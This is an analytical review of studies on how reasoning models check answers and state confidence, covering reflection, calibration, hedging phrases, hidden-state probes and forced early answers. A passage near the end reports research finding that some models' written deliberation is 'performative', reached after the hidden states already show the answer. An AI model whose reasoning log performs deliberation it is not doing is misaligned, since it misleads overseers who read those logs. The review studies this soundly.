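Many reasoning models reach an answer and then check it. To study what these checks achieve, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, divided DeepSeek-R1's logs on maths problems into 277,534 paragraphs and sorted these into 17 kinds, four of which count as reflection. Reflection made up 23.3% of the paragraphs in logs that ended in a correct answer and 22.1% in those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

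Checks made after an answer rarely changed it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing their format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and replaced three right answers with wrong ones. The models usually repeated their earlier reasoning without looking for the source of a possible error. A long, careful-looking check of this kind may not make a log more trustworthy.

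The researchers then took 62 logs in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each log after the first wrong answer and gave the model instructions and examples for identifying causes of error, considering alternatives and adjusting its strategy. This time the models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. They could evidently solve many of these problems, but they would also have corrected some if restarted from the same point without guidance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the guided reflection contributed. Every case also began with a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how many right answers the models would abandon under the same instructions.

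The pattern may also be temporary. MiniMax-M2, a newer model that the team tested later, answered 93.9% of the maths problems correctly, against 86.6% for DeepSeek-R1. In MiniMax-M2's logs, paragraphs that check the reasoning so far were more common when the answer was right.

The other differences that Chen and colleagues report are harder to separate from the effect of problem difficulty. For example, tentative guesses made up a larger share of failed logs. The researchers suggest that models resort to speculation when earlier attempts fail, but they also found that guesses become more common as problems get harder. Since they compare logs of different problems, hard problems could account for both the guesses and the failures.

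### Abandoned branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty. Ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss, each answered 300 competition maths problems and 198 science questions 16 times. For every measure, the researchers subtracted the model's average for that question, so each log was compared with the same model's other attempts at the same question. They dropped questions that a model always or never got right, because these gave no mix of correct and incorrect attempts to compare.

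The first measure of self-evaluation was the review ratio, the share of a log's characters devoted to rereading, checking or rewinding earlier work. For most models, attempts with less review were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in maths, where its attempts with more review were more often correct. Results on easier problems were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with more review.

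The second measure did better at separating right from wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each log into a diagram of steps and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is then

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

If a diagram of the snail log had five steps, and only the step to day 6 counted as abandoned, the fraction would be 20%. A step in an abandoned branch may contain no mistake, and a log with no abandoned steps can still end in a wrong answer. Even so, a lower fraction was associated with correct answers for all ten models, in both maths and science.

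This result helps explain the review ratio. A model that keeps running into dead ends has more to review, so heavy review may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. The same could be true of the abandoned branches, and Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test this.

In the first experiment, each model answered each question 64 times, and the researchers picked the answer whose log had the lowest failed-step fraction. On a set of 30 competition problems, this beat picking at random by roughly 5 to 13 points. The fraction is therefore a useful signal for choosing an answer, since computing it doesn't require knowing the correct one. The researchers also call the result causal evidence, but it doesn't show that failed steps cause wrong answers, just as a doctor who picks the patients with the lowest temperatures will pick healthier people whether or not fever does any damage.

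The second experiment is much stronger. The researchers took 80 DeepSeek-R1 logs and 160 gpt-oss-120b logs that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each log at the end of an abandoned branch and had the model continue from there, eight times. Then they repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. Each figure is the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

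| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so a model can still be influenced by an approach after rejecting it in writing and turning to another. Readers who treat "that doesn't work" as a final decision may therefore miss the candidate's effect on later reasoning.

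It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the fact that the deleted branch had failed. All these logs had ended badly, so nearly any step back towards the beginning might give the model a better chance. Deleting an equally long passage that the model had not abandoned would test whether failed branches are special. Deleting abandoned branches from logs that ended well would also help, because those dead ends may have contained useful information. For DeepSeek-R1, summarizing the branch worked almost as well as deleting it, which suggests that the harm comes more from the branch's long text than from a record of the attempt.

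### Whether the first answer stands

Another way to measure self-evaluation is to count how often a model replaces a candidate answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems, using 3,427 logs per model. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate. People checked 426 of these candidates and judged 94% to be correctly extracted.

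The researchers define a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. The candidates in the snail log are day 6, day 5, and day 5 again. The first reflection is corrective because it leads from a wrong answer to a right one, and the second is confirmatory because the answer stays the same.

Over 90% of reflections in the maths logs confirmed an earlier candidate, and for most models under 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, yet final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates.

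The 2% figure makes self-correction look rarer than it is. If the model in the snail log had confirmed day 5 eight more times, only one reflection in ten would be corrective, although the model would still have corrected its answer. Logs whose first candidate is right also leave nothing to correct. The gain in accuracy is more informative, but it should be compared with the number of wrong first candidates. If a model's first candidate is right in 70% of logs and its final answer in 73%, the net gain equals one in ten of its initial errors. The model corrected more than that if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. This is still a small gain for reflection that can take up half of the text.

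Kang and colleagues also tried stopping models once they had produced a few plausible candidates. This reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. That loss is of the same order as the models' total gain after their first candidates, so the later checks were of some use, though they used many tokens.

The models in this study produced more candidates on easier problem sets, which reverses the usual confound. If someone pooled these logs and counted repeated checks, easy problems would supply both more checks and more right answers, so checking would look more helpful than it is. Difficulty can make self-evaluation look better or worse depending on what researchers count, because changes of strategy are more common where a model is failing and confirmations are more common where it has already succeeded.

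The team trained two ordinary models on sets of logs cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, with the same total amount of text in each set. Models trained on the longest logs scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first candidates, while later changes added only 0.3 points. The team suggests that repeated checks show a model several routes through the same problem. If so, confirmations can be useful as training material even when they do little to improve the answer in the log where they appear.

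The steps before the first full candidate answer also matter. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, collected 64 logs for each of 60 competition problems from two small models. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model answer from that step alone. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the full log's final answer was right 40 percentage points less often when this early answer was wrong than when it was right. The researchers split the problems into three groups by difficulty, and the drop was 43 points for the hardest group and 33 for the easiest. This controls for difficulty only coarsely, since a model might solve one problem in the hardest group 2% of the time and another 30%, but the drop is so large and steady that difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.

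Liao and colleagues also gave the models a complete, correct solution as their first step, with the statement of the answer removed and the word "Alternatively" added at the end. In a second version, they changed the solution's result by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek model ended with the right answer in 94.8% of runs with the correct solution and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The researchers emphasise how seldom the models recovered from the error. For a study of self-evaluation, it is just as striking that Qwen3-8B failed to end with the right answer in more than a quarter of the runs that started with a correct solution. The added "Alternatively" probably contributed by prompting the model to try something else.

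### Puzzles that a program can check

Researchers need a language model to find the candidate answers in maths logs. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) avoided this in *The Illusion of Thinking* by using puzzles whose solutions are lists of moves, which a simulator can play through. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and three others, which they made harder by adding disks, blocks, checkers or passengers. They studied the logs of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

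On small puzzles, the models often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, they found the correct solution only after many wrong attempts. On large puzzles, they found no correct solution, and often settled on an early wrong attempt and used up the rest of their budget.

In Kang and colleagues' maths logs, the first candidate usually remained the final answer. On the medium puzzles, however, the models often went through wrong solutions before reaching the right one, so the later part of the log contributed a good deal to the correct answers. An average over easy and hard tasks can hide this contribution. If a model mostly gets its first candidate right, or mostly never finds a right one, its later candidates will seem to achieve little, even if they decide the result on problems of medium difficulty.

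*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes Apple's claims about the large puzzles. It argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, that output limits stopped models from writing out long solutions, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the last two points. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 disks need at least 32,767. A full list would hardly fit into the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed, although a short rule generates every move. But the Apple team observed that models began to write less as they approached the point of failure, while still well below the limit. The reply interprets this as a sign that models have some awareness of their limits.

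These objections weaken the case that models "fixate" on early errors in large puzzles. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle isn't a misjudgment, and a model that gives up on a list it has no room to write may be judging its situation well. The objections don't apply to the small puzzles, where the models kept looking after they had written a correct solution.

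## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Besides checking or changing an answer, a model can state its confidence more directly. A researcher can ask for a number, usually a percentage given with the answer, or the model may write something like "feels forced" or "this fits perfectly" in its log without being asked. Numbers are easy to compare with accuracy, but Ericsson and Simon ranked such prompted reports below spontaneous remarks. To compare the spontaneous remarks with accuracy, someone has to decide how much confidence each phrase expresses.

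### Calibration error and AUROC

A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and gets 70% of them right, then states 60% confidence in another 50 and gets 60% of them right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points in the first bin and matches it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

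AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether a model states higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives its two right answers 90% and 70% and its two wrong answers 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence values would give about 0.5.

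A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. These two invented models each get 70 of 100 questions right:

| Invented model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 85% | 0.26 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify its 30 wrong answers. Although Model B is badly overconfident, a reader who knew that it states 85% confidence when it is wrong could use that figure to find every error.

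ECE also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model whose stated confidence is always 85% has an ECE of 0.15 when it gets 70% of questions right and 0.75 when it gets 10% right, even though it judges its answers the same way in both cases.

### Four reasoning models asked for a number

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Findings of EACL 2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. They wanted to know whether the ratings matched the models' accuracy, and whether the match improved with longer reasoning or when a model examined the reasoning behind an answer.

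The models were generally overconfident and often stated confidence above 85% even when wrong. Their overconfidence was slight on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older sets of exam-style questions, where all four models got over 90% right. Calibration was worse on StrategyQA, which requires unstated intermediate steps, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, no model reached 40% accuracy.

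For each model, the researchers correlated accuracy with ECE across the five sets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, which was the best calibrated overall. A correlation of −1 would result if a model's stated confidence were the same high number on every set, because its ECE would be that number minus its accuracy. It would also result if confidence fell in proportion to the drop in accuracy on harder sets, but by too little. In either case, Gemini's confidence didn't fall enough when the questions became harder.

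The researchers varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. Averaged over the five sets, more reasoning raised accuracy and lowered ECE, although their abstract says deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. This difference makes sense, because extra thinking can fix a calculation but can't supply a date the model never learned.

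The clearest evidence of growing overconfidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But o3-mini's confidence in right answers may have risen just as much. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning made stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

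Researchers gave a model the earlier reasoning in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE), while a request to find flaws lowered it. One model had dated an art commission to 1961 instead of 1969 with 75% confidence, but lowered this to 20% after looking for flaws. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated after reviewing the reasoning, but Claude became worse. On a chemistry question, Claude first gave its wrong answer 90% confidence, then raised this to 95% in all three versions of the review.

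These gains may have come without the models recognising their errors. Asking a model to look for flaws may lower its stated confidence whether or not it finds any, and lower confidence reduces ECE in an overconfident model. Where the thought log was inaccessible, as with o3-mini, the researchers asked the model to include its reasoning in its response, so it reviewed an account written for a reader instead of its real thought log.

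### Why other studies found better calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four bases. On six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The main tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This looks like a copying error, so the true count could differ.

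The paper's best evidence comes from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions on which long reasoning barely improves accuracy. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model got 71.8% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's logs got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. Since accuracy was almost the same, nearly all of the improvement in calibration must come from changes in stated confidence. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% confidence bin, while the reasoning model used a wider range.

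Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found similar gains on reasoning tasks. They included DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and DeepSeek-R1:

| Questions | Accuracy, V3 → R1 | ECE, V3 → R1 | AUROC, V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 23.0% → 68.0% | 0.570 → 0.136 | 0.798 → 0.942 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 48.5% → 68.7% | 0.354 → 0.082 | 0.719 → 0.793 |
| Mixed graduate subjects (SuperGPQA) | 39.3% → 60.3% | 0.427 → 0.160 | 0.645 → 0.657 |
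| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 21.4% → 29.7% | 0.515 → 0.324 | 0.695 → 0.705 |

On SuperGPQA, R1's expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half of V3's, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, so its stated confidence was barely more useful for picking out wrong answers. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 82% for V3 and 76% for R1. Roughly four fifths of the improvement in ECE would then come from R1's higher accuracy.

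The studies conflict partly because they compare different things. A reasoning model can be less overconfident than an ordinary one and still be overconfident. Yoon and colleagues note that even their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

Calibration depends at least as much on the questions. The Qwen reasoning model that had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA scored 0.702 in Zeng and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, where it got only 7.3% right. The ordinary Qwen model did somewhat better on SimpleQA, at 0.623. It also said it didn't know far more often, leaving 2,492 questions unanswered across SimpleQA and a second factual set, against 76 for the reasoning version. The researchers computed ECE only on attempted questions, so it doesn't reflect doubt that a model expresses by declining to answer.

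How researchers ask for confidence also changes the result. Yoon and colleagues had models assess their confidence step by step and then choose one of ten labelled ranges, such as "almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Zeng and colleagues usually asked for a percentage along with the answer. When they asked in a separate turn instead, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA worsened from 0.324 to 0.551, but the ECE of Qwen's reasoning version on competition maths improved from 0.240 to 0.193. Mei and colleagues worded the initial request in four ways and found little difference, so the timing of the question may matter more than its phrasing.

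Researchers also use "longer reasoning" to mean different things. Zeng and colleagues compared logs of different questions and found that models, particularly DeepSeek-R1, stated lower confidence after longer logs. Question difficulty may account for this. Mei and colleagues instead allowed more reasoning on the same questions. Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of the log, which did not reliably improve calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, argues that reasoning budgets cause overconfidence, but its heaviest budget is about 2,048 tokens, whereas Zeng and colleagues saw calibration worsen in small models only beyond 10,000.

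*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could guess how much confidence experts had attached to statements in UN climate reports: low, medium, high or very high. A model counted as "overconfident" if it guessed too high a label. Larger thinking budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident in this sense. But a model can guess too high a label while being unsure of its guess, so the result is weak evidence of how models judge their own answers.

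### Hedging words as a measure of confidence

Researchers have also tried to read confidence from the wording of the log itself. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted two kinds of phrases: hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and announcements of checks, such as "let me verify". They combined the counts into a hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{announced checks} + 1}$$

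A high ratio means the log contains many hedges and few announced checks. Across seven models and three sets of questions, the ratio averaged an AUROC of 0.751, about the same as stated confidence (0.745). Combining the two gave 0.790, so each contains some information the other lacks.

Texts without any hedges ended in a right answer 96% of the time, compared with about 80% overall. This could help decide which answers to check first. The researchers put the corrected figure at 99.4%, because most of the 54 apparent errors involved faulty answer keys, format mismatches or ambiguous questions. But they re-examined only the apparent errors, not the 1,330 answers marked right, so the correction could only raise the figure.

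*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that labelled classroom conversations. It reports more "might" and "could" in incorrect reasoning and more "because" and "therefore" in correct reasoning. Difficulty could explain much of this result, as it seems to for the written doubts that Nyandwi and colleagues counted.

Final answers contain much less of this information. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when not asked to state their confidence. The wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56. The ratio may have done better because a log gives a model far more room to hedge than a short answer does.

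Hedges can also accompany higher confidence, contrary to what a reader would expect. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested which phrases in a log were associated with high confidence, measured by the probability of the chosen option rather than a stated number. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's logs, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence and "double check" with lower. Some phrases may simply reflect the type of question. "Subtract", which appears mostly in arithmetic, was also associated with lower confidence.

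To test whether the phrases affect confidence, the researchers told models to avoid the five most strongly associated with high confidence and, in another run, to use them. The Qwen model's ECE fell slightly in both cases, from 0.334 to 0.318 and 0.312, which is hard to explain if the phrases themselves cause overconfidence. A Llama model's ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079 when it avoided them, but its accuracy dropped from 62% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. Like invented model A, it was fairly well calibrated, but its confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.528). Ozaki and colleagues describe suppressing the phrases as improving calibration without loss of performance, which clearly isn't true of this model.

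Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" from their Qwen model's logs, then asked the model for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. Without the hedges, the model's stated confidence was almost always either 95% or 65%, and its answers were usually right at 95% and wrong at 65%. The hedges evidently influenced the stated confidence, so low confidence after a hesitant log doesn't independently confirm the doubt. But the model could still separate right answers from wrong ones without them. Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened both measures, raising ECE to 0.161 and lowering AUROC to 0.734.

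### What a phrase of doubt is worth

Counting uncertainty words in a thought log measures stated confidence well only if those words usually express uncertainty. The rules in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) count "approximately" and "often" as uncertainty markers, so a model that correctly writes "approximately" before a rounded number scores as less certain. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that "wait" appeared in 73% of cases where Qwen3 and similar models expressed uncertainty. Someone counting "wait" would need to know how often the word expresses uncertainty when it appears, which this figure doesn't show.

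Readers also cannot rely on the ordinary strength of a phrase. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean probability of 1.00 for "pretty sure", 0.71 for "I think" and 0.68 for "almost certain". Converting these phrases to percentages by their usual English meaning would put them in the wrong order.

The meaning of a hedge depends even more on the model's habits. In Pandey and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged in all but 7 of 775 texts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged in fewer than half of its texts. Both companies supplied summaries rather than full logs, so some of this difference may come from the summarisers. But full logs differed too, with no hedge in 4% of those from the smallest Qwen3 model and 30% of those from gpt-oss-20b. The researchers had to build a separate word list for each model.

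The value of a phrase depends on how much more often a particular model uses it when it is wrong:

$$\text{odds of error after the phrase} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{right})}$$

Two hypothetical models each get 20% of their answers wrong. The first writes "maybe" in 98% of its logs for wrong answers and 95% of its logs for right ones, so an answer whose log contains the word still has only about a 20.5% chance of being wrong. The second writes it in 60% of its logs for wrong answers and 15% of its logs for right ones, which makes that chance 50%. A reader who ranked the models by how often they wrote "maybe" would call the first less confident, when it may only be wordier.

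These calculations concern the final answer, but a doubt in a log is often about a candidate that the model later drops. In the snail log, the model writes "Hmm, wait" after day 6, and its final answer is day 5, which is correct. If doubts are counted over the whole log, that one counts against day 5. To find out how well "feels forced" predicts that one of Grok's riddle answers is wrong, someone would have to compare how often the candidates it describes that way are right with how often the other candidates it considers for the same riddle are right.

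## Comparing the log with hidden states and forced answers

The wording of a log is a poor guide to a model's confidence unless the reader knows that model's habits. Instead of relying on the wording, researchers can read the hidden states with a probe, or cut the log short and make the model answer at once. Either method could help explain cases like the Tabasco riddle, in which Claude worked out the right answer and then dropped it. However, outsiders can use these methods only on open models.

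### Training a probe on candidate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a candidate answer in a log was correct. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They split each log into paragraphs and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracts the candidate from each chunk and compares it with the known answer. Chunks without a candidate join the nearest chunk that has one.
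3. The researchers record the hidden state of the model's last layer at the last token of each chunk.
4. They train a small classifier to predict from that state whether the candidate is right.

In its simplest form, which often worked about as well as larger ones, the classifier is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Most candidates in the logs are right, so the researchers gave the wrong ones extra weight during training.

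If each sentence of the snail log were its own paragraph, the first chunk would end at "day 6" and be labeled "wrong". The probe would correctly read the hidden state before the model had written "Hmm, wait". But if the model writes "wait, let me reread the question" and proposes nothing new, the merging rule in step 2 may join that passage to the candidate before it, and the probe would then read the hidden state only after the written doubt.

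Zhang and colleagues tested six open models, five of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's logs. They describe every AUROC as above 0.7, but their tables include a 0.67 for logic puzzles. The best AUROC was above 0.9, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. That test had only 30 problems, so its result is less certain than the others. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.1 and never above 0.14.

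A probe is more convincing if it also works on problems unlike those it learned from. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC values were:

| Probe trained on | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Competition maths (AIME) | Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

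Probes trained on maths did poorly on logic, but so did the probe trained on logic, which scored only 0.67 there and did better on all three sets of maths problems. Correctness may be harder to detect from this model's logic logs. The logic probe's probabilities transferred to maths much less well than its rankings, with calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.31.

The researchers also trained a probe on hidden states from earlier in each chunk. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. They conclude that the hidden states predict correctness before the answer appears in the text. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. About 77% of the candidates in this set were right, so always guessing "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC, which such guessing can't improve, also rose towards the end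 of the chunk.

### Information the model has and information it uses

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when the Llama model should stop. They ended each of its logs on MATH problems at the first candidate to which the probe gave a high enough probability. A threshold of 85% saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% saved 19% of the tokens and did not change accuracy.

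They conclude that reasoning models have information about correctness but don't use it efficiently. The experiment shows that the models have some of this information, but it is harder to establish that they fail to use it, because a model may have used it to keep its answer. If training rewards right answers regardless of length, a model has little reason to stop once it has one, and it can keep writing without doubting its answer.

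Finding information in the hidden states also doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe learned from thousands of candidates that someone had already marked right or wrong, but the model had no such marks when it wrote the candidates. A probe trained this way will pick up anything in the hidden states that correlates with right answers, such as signs that the problem is easy or that the same number has come up three times. The model may compute these things for other purposes and never use them to judge a candidate.

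### Making the model answer early

To force an answer, the researcher cuts the log and adds the end-of-reasoning marker, followed by the opening of an answer. The researcher then records the probability of each possible answer.

Interrupting a model to force an answer can distort the result. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) collected forced answers to multiple-choice questions from five open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, wrote its answer inside a box in 27% of its logs. This formatting pushed the forced answer towards option A, so the model's accuracy fell when the researchers supplied the last tenth of the log.

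A forced answer also doesn't show where the model would have ended up, because reasoning that gives a wrong forced answer early on can still reach the right one. Ballon and colleagues took partial logs that had led one model to a wrong forced answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first fifth of a log on graduate science questions, the second model was right in 21 to 34% of cases when it had to answer at once and 43 to 68% when it could continue the reasoning, depending on the pair of models.

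### Easy questions and hard ones

If a forced answer or a probe reveals the model's final answer long before the log does, someone reading the log may think the model is still undecided when it has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater*. They used exam-style questions from MMLU, which mostly need recall, and harder science questions from GPQA. At each point in a log, they used a probe, a forced answer and a log reader to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. The log reader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question, the options and the text so far.

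Unlike Zhang and colleagues' probe, theirs predicts the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, and combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU logs, its prediction matched the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A probe that read one token at a time matched it 32% of the time, little better than guessing.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the log reader caught up later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To put a number on this, the researchers compared how quickly the accuracy of each method rose through the log. In the table, 0 means that the log reader improved at the same rate as the probe or the forced answers:

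| Model and questions | Probe against log reader | Forced answer against log reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU largely performative, because the text reads as deliberation after the hidden states already point to the answer. They call the reasoning on GPQA genuine. The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss's performativity score on the harder GPQA questions is still about half its MMLU score. The score compares how fast the probe and the log reader improve, so it would be 0 if the probe kept a constant lead.

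Part of the lag on MMLU comes from the log reader's instructions. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself and to give no prediction when the text showed no clear preference. These rules are sensible for measuring what the log has revealed, but they left the log reader with almost no evidence at the start, when the probe could already use the model's processing of the question.

On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to one option before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. A coder reading the log would reasonably label this passage as weighing candidates. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top answer was initially one that would have been right in Python 2. When the log reached the difference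 between the versions, the answer in the text and the probe's top answer changed together.

The researchers also checked whether changes of mind in the text coincide with changes in the hidden states. They write in the abstract that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their figures show a weaker link. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 logs on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These logs still contained 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, about half the rate of 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

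The timing of written reconsiderations was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA, and in gpt-oss the written change tended to come before the probe's shift. Widening or narrowing the time window changed the results substantially. A "wait" in one of these logs is modest evidence that the model was less settled on that question, but it doesn't show that anything changed inside the model at that moment.

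### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer stops changing. They forced an answer after every sentence of logs by gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model, on maths, logic and science problems. If $p_i$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence $i$, then the contribution of that sentence is

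$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

The sentence with the largest $\Delta_i$ is the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss's logs on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumped at one sentence. After the boundary, the forced answer almost always matched the final one.

Gemma reached this point after 13 to 23% of its tokens, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss after 43 to 68%. Much of the remaining text was hedging and rechecking that did not change the forced answer. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections confirm an earlier candidate. Many of the doubts in a log therefore come after the decision and should not be counted as part of it.

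Before the boundary, the forced answer in many logs was temporarily a different one, to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.69. gpt-oss's logs with such temporary answers were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). When gpt-oss solved the same MATH problem twice, the two logs typically shared 71% of all the temporary answers that appeared in either, so these answers are evidently more than random slips.

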